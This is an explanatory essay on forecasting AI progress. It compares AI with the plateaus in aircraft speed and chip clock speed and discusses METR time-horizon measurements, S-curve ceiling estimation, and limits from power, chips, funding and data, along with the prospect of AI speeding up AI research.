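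Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI objected to estimating AI's computing needs from biology in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and computer programs use computation so differently that the brain's total is almost no guide to how much an AI needs. Cotra partly concedes this by leaving a wide range between her anchors. Training GPT-6 Astra took about 900 times as much computation as her lowest anchor and about a 100-trillionth of her highest.

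The gap between the highest and lowest anchors also matters less when progress is fast. It spans 17 orders of magnitude. Developers would need 43 years to cross it at Cotra's assumed rate of 2.5-fold a year and 14 years at 15-fold a year, though spending cannot grow that fast for so long. With better chips alone, they would need 98 years.

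## Does the levelling-off of aircraft speed tell us anything about AI?

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor used aircraft speeds to argue against assuming that AI would keep improving through scaling, or training larger models on more data with more computation. Aircraft speeds stopped rising in the 1970s and processor clock speeds in the 2000s. Both trends ended suddenly, with no sign in the earlier data that they would.

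The top speed of crewed vehicles rose at an accelerating rate for 140 years before it levelled off in 1969. Extending the clock-speed trend for ten years from 2004 would have produced a forecast that was wrong by a factor of about 25. The same ten-year extension of the airspeed record from 1965 would have been wrong by a factor of only 1.7, because that trend was much less steep. The faster a quantity has been growing, the larger the error in extending its trend once growth stops, and some measures of AI have been growing about tenfold a year.

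Narayanan and Kapoor explained both plateaus as commercial decisions. Processor makers stopped raising clock speeds because doing so cost too much and brought little benefit, and airlines came to care more about fuel than speed. They added that the American ban on supersonic flight over land could not be the whole explanation, since it did not apply to the military, which has the fastest aircraft. If a trend ends when companies stop paying for it, its past course is of little help in predicting when that will happen.

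They also made an argument that applied only to AI. The scaling laws that made progress look predictable describe how well a model predicts the next word. Users care about what a model can do, and no such law describes when new abilities appear. Next-word prediction could therefore keep improving smoothly while useful new abilities stopped appearing.

The two thought language models might have a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left, or none. Narayanan thought it more likely than not that scaling had already ended.

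### What happened after 2024

The best-known measure of AI progress since then is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's staff time human experts on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and record which tasks each model completes. They then fit a curve of roughly this form:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human expert, and b determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The constant h is the 50% time horizon, because P is one half when t equals h. It measures how difficult the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them much faster than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third,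 always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
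| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from an earlier, smaller set of tasks, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The first two rows show why a plateau was a reasonable guess in 2024, although nobody had yet calculated time horizons. Over the next two years the horizon grew about 180-fold.

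The latest measurements are imprecise because few of the tasks are long enough to challenge the newest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. Even 5.3 hours would mean a doubling time of a little over six months since o3, slightly faster than the long-run trend. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March that seemed much too low to her.

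Part of the growth in AI time horizons may come from how they are measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through that easy range in 2024 and early 2025, which probably made progress look faster than it was, but the growth since o3 has been beyond that range.

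The human times are uncertain too, since some people fail a task and nobody has completed some of the longest ones. ErnestScribbler (2026) added this uncertainty to the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if the people timed on the harder tasks were more skilled, a possible bias that remains untested.

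Progress also sped up on three of four other measures of ability in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure and checked how well they predicted later results. The best fit was usually two straight lines, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, in which a model has only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three are weighted towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train a model on its own successes.

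By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes abilities that are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Earlier in November, METR (2026) had judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

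Models do much worse where success depends on judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor said he was not surprised that the models fell short on open-ended tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of employees.

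In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Naam compared the length of task that models complete 80% of the time in the companies' own data with an extrapolation of the METR trend. The extrapolation gave 26.7 hours for September 2026, while the companies' figures for real research tasks were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolation was therefore 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. When Naam compared the same models on both measures, the gap fell to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

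Some of this gap comes from extrapolating beyond what METR has measured. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% also shortens the horizon a great deal. The first estimates for Opus 4.6 were about an hour at 80% and 14.5 hours at 50%. Anthropic, which has published less data of this kind, may also be ahead of the other two companies. But Naam found that OpenAI's horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. Four months is too short to establish a plateau, but one might first appear in data like this.

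Narayanan's guess about the date was wrong, but the wider range that he and Kapoor gave is still consistent with the evidence. GPT-4 used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations in training, and the largest known run of 2026, for GPT-6 Astra, used about 47 times as many. That is an increase of 1.7 orders of magnitude, within the couple of orders of magnitude that they allowed. Their general point about trend lines also still holds, because one failed forecast does not make it any easier to see in the data when a trend will stop.

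### Can early data reveal a ceiling?

METR does not fit an S-curve to its time-horizon data because the growth has shown no sign of slowing. If the data cover only the early part of an S-curve, small changes in them would produce very different estimates of its ceiling.

Stuart Armstrong, who had volunteers grade Ray Kurzweil's predictions, identifies a deeper problem in *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*. If growth followed the simplest S-curve exactly, three perfect measurements would be enough to calculate the ceiling. But many different curves start exponentially and then level off. A more general equation is

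rate of growth of q = k·q·(1 − f(q/L))

where L is the ceiling and f describes how strongly growth is held back at each stage. In the simplest S-curve, f(x) is just x. Suppose instead that it is x⁴. At 10% of the ceiling, growth then runs at 99.99% of the exponential rate instead of 90%, and halfway up it still runs at 94% instead of 50%. If the obstacle has no effect at all until late in the process, early data contains no information about it, however accurate the measurements are.

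Aircraft met an obstacle of this kind. Drag rises sharply close to the speed of sound. Engineers knew this from physics and wind tunnels, but nobody could have inferred it from the speeds of 1930s airliners. Gabrielli and von Karman plotted the upturn in 1950, eight years before the Boeing 707 entered service. In 1974, Dennard's group described the leakage that stopped clock speeds from rising thirty years later. In both cases, people who studied the mechanism had better information than those who studied the trend, although they could not work out from the mechanism alone when the trend would end.

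Armstrong likewise recommends looking outside the data for a ceiling. An epidemic, for example, cannot infect more people than the population contains, whatever the early case counts. A forecaster who knows the ceiling can draw the pure exponential up to it and then estimate how far the real curve will lag behind.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's results from early 2026, applies similar reasoning to AI. It calculates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. One reason was that developers were rapidly increasing the computation they used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is trained to repeat what worked. Reinforcement learning began as a small share of total computation, so it could grow much faster than the total for a while, but only until it made up nearly all of it. The post therefore predicted that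 progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's later measurements at Anthropic point to faster progress since October 2025, so no such slowdown had begun there by autumn 2026.

Forecasters who fit S-curves tend to put the ceiling too low. Wagenvoort (2026), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *A brief exploration of S-curves*, tested this on artificial data with a known ceiling. Each of the 10,000 simulation runs generated 50 yearly observations with random noise and fitted a curve to them.

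| When the data reached 5% of the true ceiling | Median estimate of the ceiling | Middle half of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Fit that matched how the noise arose | 0.4 × true value | 0.2 to 0.55 × |
| Common alternative (non-linear least squares) | 0.7 × true value | 0.2 to 20 × |

With the first method, the typical forecast stayed close to the real curve only until about 20% of the ceiling, then levelled off far too soon. This bias lasted until the data covered 30 to 40% of the rise, but estimates of the growth rate were almost unbiased from the start. A forecaster can therefore use early data to estimate how fast something is growing long before they can estimate where the growth will end.

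Wagenvoort also made forecasts with uncertainty ranges, based on 120 historical cases of technologies spreading. The median forecast for solar power in 2050 is about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year, with a 90% range of 13,000 to 470,000. All of this work concerns how widely people adopt a technology, where there must be a ceiling, such as the number of buyers. Performance may follow other patterns, and nobody knows whether AI ability is at 5% of a ceiling or 50%.

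Another approach is to ask how often technological progress has stopped in the past. AI Impacts found 18 plateaus in eleven series, lasting from 5 to 53 years and 21 years on average. It also found 23 periods of progress, which averaged 20 years and so totalled about 460. That is one stop for every 26 years of progress, which implies a chance of roughly 30% that a trend will stop within a given decade.

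That figure is probably too high, since AI Impacts set out to find plateaus. Two of the 18 were periods when the energy of particle accelerators grew more slowly but never stopped growing. Some of the others coincided with the Second World War. The average length is probably too short, because the plateau in the altitude record had not ended when the researchers measured it.

One case in the collection shows that very fast progress can stall. After the invention of the laser, the brightest artificial light became ten billion times more intense in 16 years, doubling about every six months, which is close to the growth rate of AI time horizons since 2019. The record then did not improve for 19 years.

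A plateau in AI may also be hard to recognise. Aircraft speed has a natural unit, and an extra 100 km/h is the same amount at any speed. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that AI ability has no such unit. A small rise in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse, so claims that AI is improving exponentially or levelling off depend on the choice of measure.

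### AI compared with chips and vehicles

Trend lines are a poor guide to how or when a trend will end, so it is better to compare the causes behind them. The table lists the features that contributed most to the difference in progress between chips and vehicles, and one that matters mainly for AI.

| Feature | Chips | Vehicles | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | Very distant in the 1970s | Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound | No known ceiling on ability in general |
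| What the product carries | Bits, which can be any size | People, who have a fixed size | Information, but some work waits on people and experiments |
| Cost of better performance | Falling, as long as shrinking worked | Twice the speed takes eight times the power | Half the prediction error takes about a million times the computation |
| Demand | Lower prices raised total revenue | Most passengers preferred low fares to speed | Rising fast, partly on investors' expectations |
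| Successor methods | Vacuum tubes, transistors, chips | Propellers, then jets, then none for airliners | LSTMs, transformers, reasoning models |
| Effect on its own development | Some, through design software | Very little | Large and apparently growing |

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so no law of physics prevents a machine from reaching human ability on modest power. Nobody has identified a ceiling above human ability, except on particular tasks. For example, no program can improve on perfect play in chess or predict the toss of a fair coin better than chance.

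AI most resembles vehicles in needing disproportionately more resources for each improvement, and its requirements rise even more steeply. If the error in predicting text is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute, then halving the error takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. Doubling a vehicle's speed takes only eight times as much power to overcome drag.

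How much steeply rising input requirements slow progress also depends on how fast the inputs grow. The effective computation used for the largest models, which includes gains from better algorithms, has grown about 15-fold a year. At that rate, a million-fold increase takes about five years. Engines of a given weight became only about 5.7% more powerful each year, and at that rate a vehicle's speed takes more than 35 years to double. AI could therefore keep improving even if each gain required a much larger increase in inputs than it did for aircraft, but only as long as its inputs kept growing that quickly.

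Concorde had empty seats because few people would pay for extra speed. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor expected something similar for AI. They thought existing models were capable enough for many uses and cost was the main barrier to adoption, so developers would compete to make models smaller and cheaper. Prices did fall quickly, but customers and investors also kept paying for more capable models.

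In 2025 AI chips' performance per dollar rose 1.8-fold and customers bought 2.8 times as much computing power. If the lower price caused all of that growth, the elasticity of demand was ln 2.8 / ln 1.8, or about 1.75, compared with 1.29 in Moore's figures for transistors. This is only one year of data, and much of the money came from companies that expected future profits. If those profits do not appear, demand could fall quickly.

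AI researchers have also kept finding successors to existing methods. Reasoning models, like the jet engine, brought an immediate jump in performance followed by a steeper trend. But successors to the piston engine also raised aircraft speeds for decades, until no faster kind of airliner was worth flying, so AI's record so far doesn't guarantee another successful method.

Some work takes a certain time however clever the worker is, and this limits AI in the way that the fixed size of a passenger limits transport. A drug trial has to wait for patients to respond, and a company may need months to change how its staff work. A fast AI model speeds up everything around these steps but not the steps themselves, much as faster aircraft don't shorten queues at the airport.

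### AI that speeds up AI research

Faster aircraft did not help engineers design better ones, but AI models write code and run experiments for the people who develop their successors. If AI models contribute enough to this work, progress could keep accelerating with little human effort, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. METR estimated that scores on a combined benchmark index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence of this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the broader estimate as roughly twice the earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR saw no bottleneck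 or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence could also be interpreted in more than one way.

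A small experiment points the same way. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models and asked them to make a training script run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared the models with each other, so it does not show how much either improves on working alone. The task also had a single, easily measured goal.

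The work that AI cannot yet do limits how much it can speed up research. Amdahl's law applies to a research team as well as to a chip, so research can become ten times as fast only if AI takes over at least 90% of the work. The poor results on judgment tasks matter because choosing what to study and deciding whether to trust a result may soon take up most of the remaining time. In September 2026 METR thought that Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but it was uncertain.

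Even partial automation of research would weaken one of the pressures that slowed progress in chips. Manufacturers had to keep doubling the number of researchers to sustain Moore's law, and people take decades to raise and train. If AI models can do the same work, a company can add researchers by buying computers, though it would still need enough computing power for their experiments.

### What could act as drag or regulation

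Electricity is the closest equivalent to the power an engine has to supply. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Some of that came from training runs becoming 1.4 times longer each year, and some from chips, whose performance per watt improved about 1.56-fold. The power needed therefore grew by

5 / (1.4 × 1.56) = 2.3 times a year

If a training run needs 1 gigawatt today and power demand grows 2.3-fold a year, a run five years from now would need about 64 gigawatts, more than a tenth of average US electricity use. This calculation ignores cooling, which would raise the figure, and simpler number formats, which would lower it. A company could spread the work over many sites, but power stations and transmission lines take years to build, so growth at this rate cannot last long.

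The supply of chips imposes a similar limit. After adjusting for longer runs, the computing power devoted to the largest run has grown about 3.6-fold a year, while sales of new AI computing power have grown 2.5-fold a year. If the largest run used 5% of the world's capacity today and both rates continued, the largest run would need all of the world's capacity in a little over eight years.

Money may run out sooner. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and spending on AI chips grew 1.6-fold in 2025. At that rate, capital spending would exceed the world's output in about ten years. Moore made a similar calculation about chip sales, and their growth did slow.

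An end to spending growth would slow AI progress but would not by itself stop it. Even if training runs also stopped getting longer, price-performance would still improve by 49% a year and algorithms perhaps threefold a year. Effective computation would then grow 4.5-fold a year instead of 15-fold, which is 55% of the earlier rate on a logarithmic scale. The true figure would probably be lower, since progress in algorithms also depends on computation. Aircraft had no comparable source of improvement once their builders stopped paying for more power.

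Narayanan and Kapoor gave most weight to data. They argued that developers were already using all the text they could easily get. YouTube was a possible further source, with some 150 billion minutes of video, but much of it had no useful speech. They estimated that the transcripts would come to far less than the 15 trillion tokens used to train the model Llama 3, even before developers removed duplicates and poor material.

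Developers then found another source of training data in the models' own attempts at problems with checkable answers. Narayanan and Kapoor had suggested that this might work in programming, but they expected such fields to be the exception. Progress since then has been fastest in programming and mathematics. The most important open question about data is probably whether developers can extend the method to work that can't be checked automatically.

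Governments and companies could also slow AI on purpose. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. If every developer had stopped all work for six weeks, time horizons would have been 13% lower than otherwise if they double every seven months, or 23% lower if they grow tenfold a year. But only Anthropic delayed, and it continued its smaller-scale research. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

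The American ban on supersonic flight over land has lasted since 1973. A lasting limit on AI would have to cover many companies in several countries. If governments agreed on one, the obvious place to apply it would be the supply of the most advanced chips, because only a few manufacturers can make them and nearly all of those manufacturers depend on machines from ASML.

### Large effects without higher speeds

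In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compares AI with flight for a different purpose. He likens the AI research that began in 1956 to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning, the training of large neural networks, to the engine that made powered flight possible. Aircraft went on to transform war, trade and travel over the rest of the twentieth century. Their engines changed completely in that time, and Brooks expects something better to replace deep learning too.

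On this view, a technology's effects can keep growing after its performance levels off. Airliners have flown at about the same speed since 1958, yet air travel has become cheaper and much safer, and far more people now fly. If AI models stopped improving tomorrow, companies would still have years of work to do making them reliable and cheap and fitting them into ordinary jobs.

In Brooks's analogy, however, reaching human-level intelligence is like reaching the Moon. No improvement to a winged aircraft could get anyone there, because it needs air to fly. People had to invent rockets, which work on different principles, and he thinks human-level AI will need a similar invention. He argues that AI researchers do not know how hard that will be, just as people who did not know the size of their planet could not tell how hard it would be to reach orbit. On a planet with Earth's density but twice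 its diameter, gravity would be twice as strong and chemical rockets probably could not reach orbit.

Brooks admits that he held his view first and found the analogy afterwards. The analogy illustrates the possibility that deep learning has a ceiling below human ability, but provides no evidence that it does. The models' weakness in judgment is consistent with such a ceiling, and also with a gap that further training will close. Brooks expects human-level AI to take a very long time, but the history of flight does not support that prediction. Piston-engined aircraft set their last absolute speed record in 1939, and only thirty years later the crew of Apollo 10 flew around the Moon.
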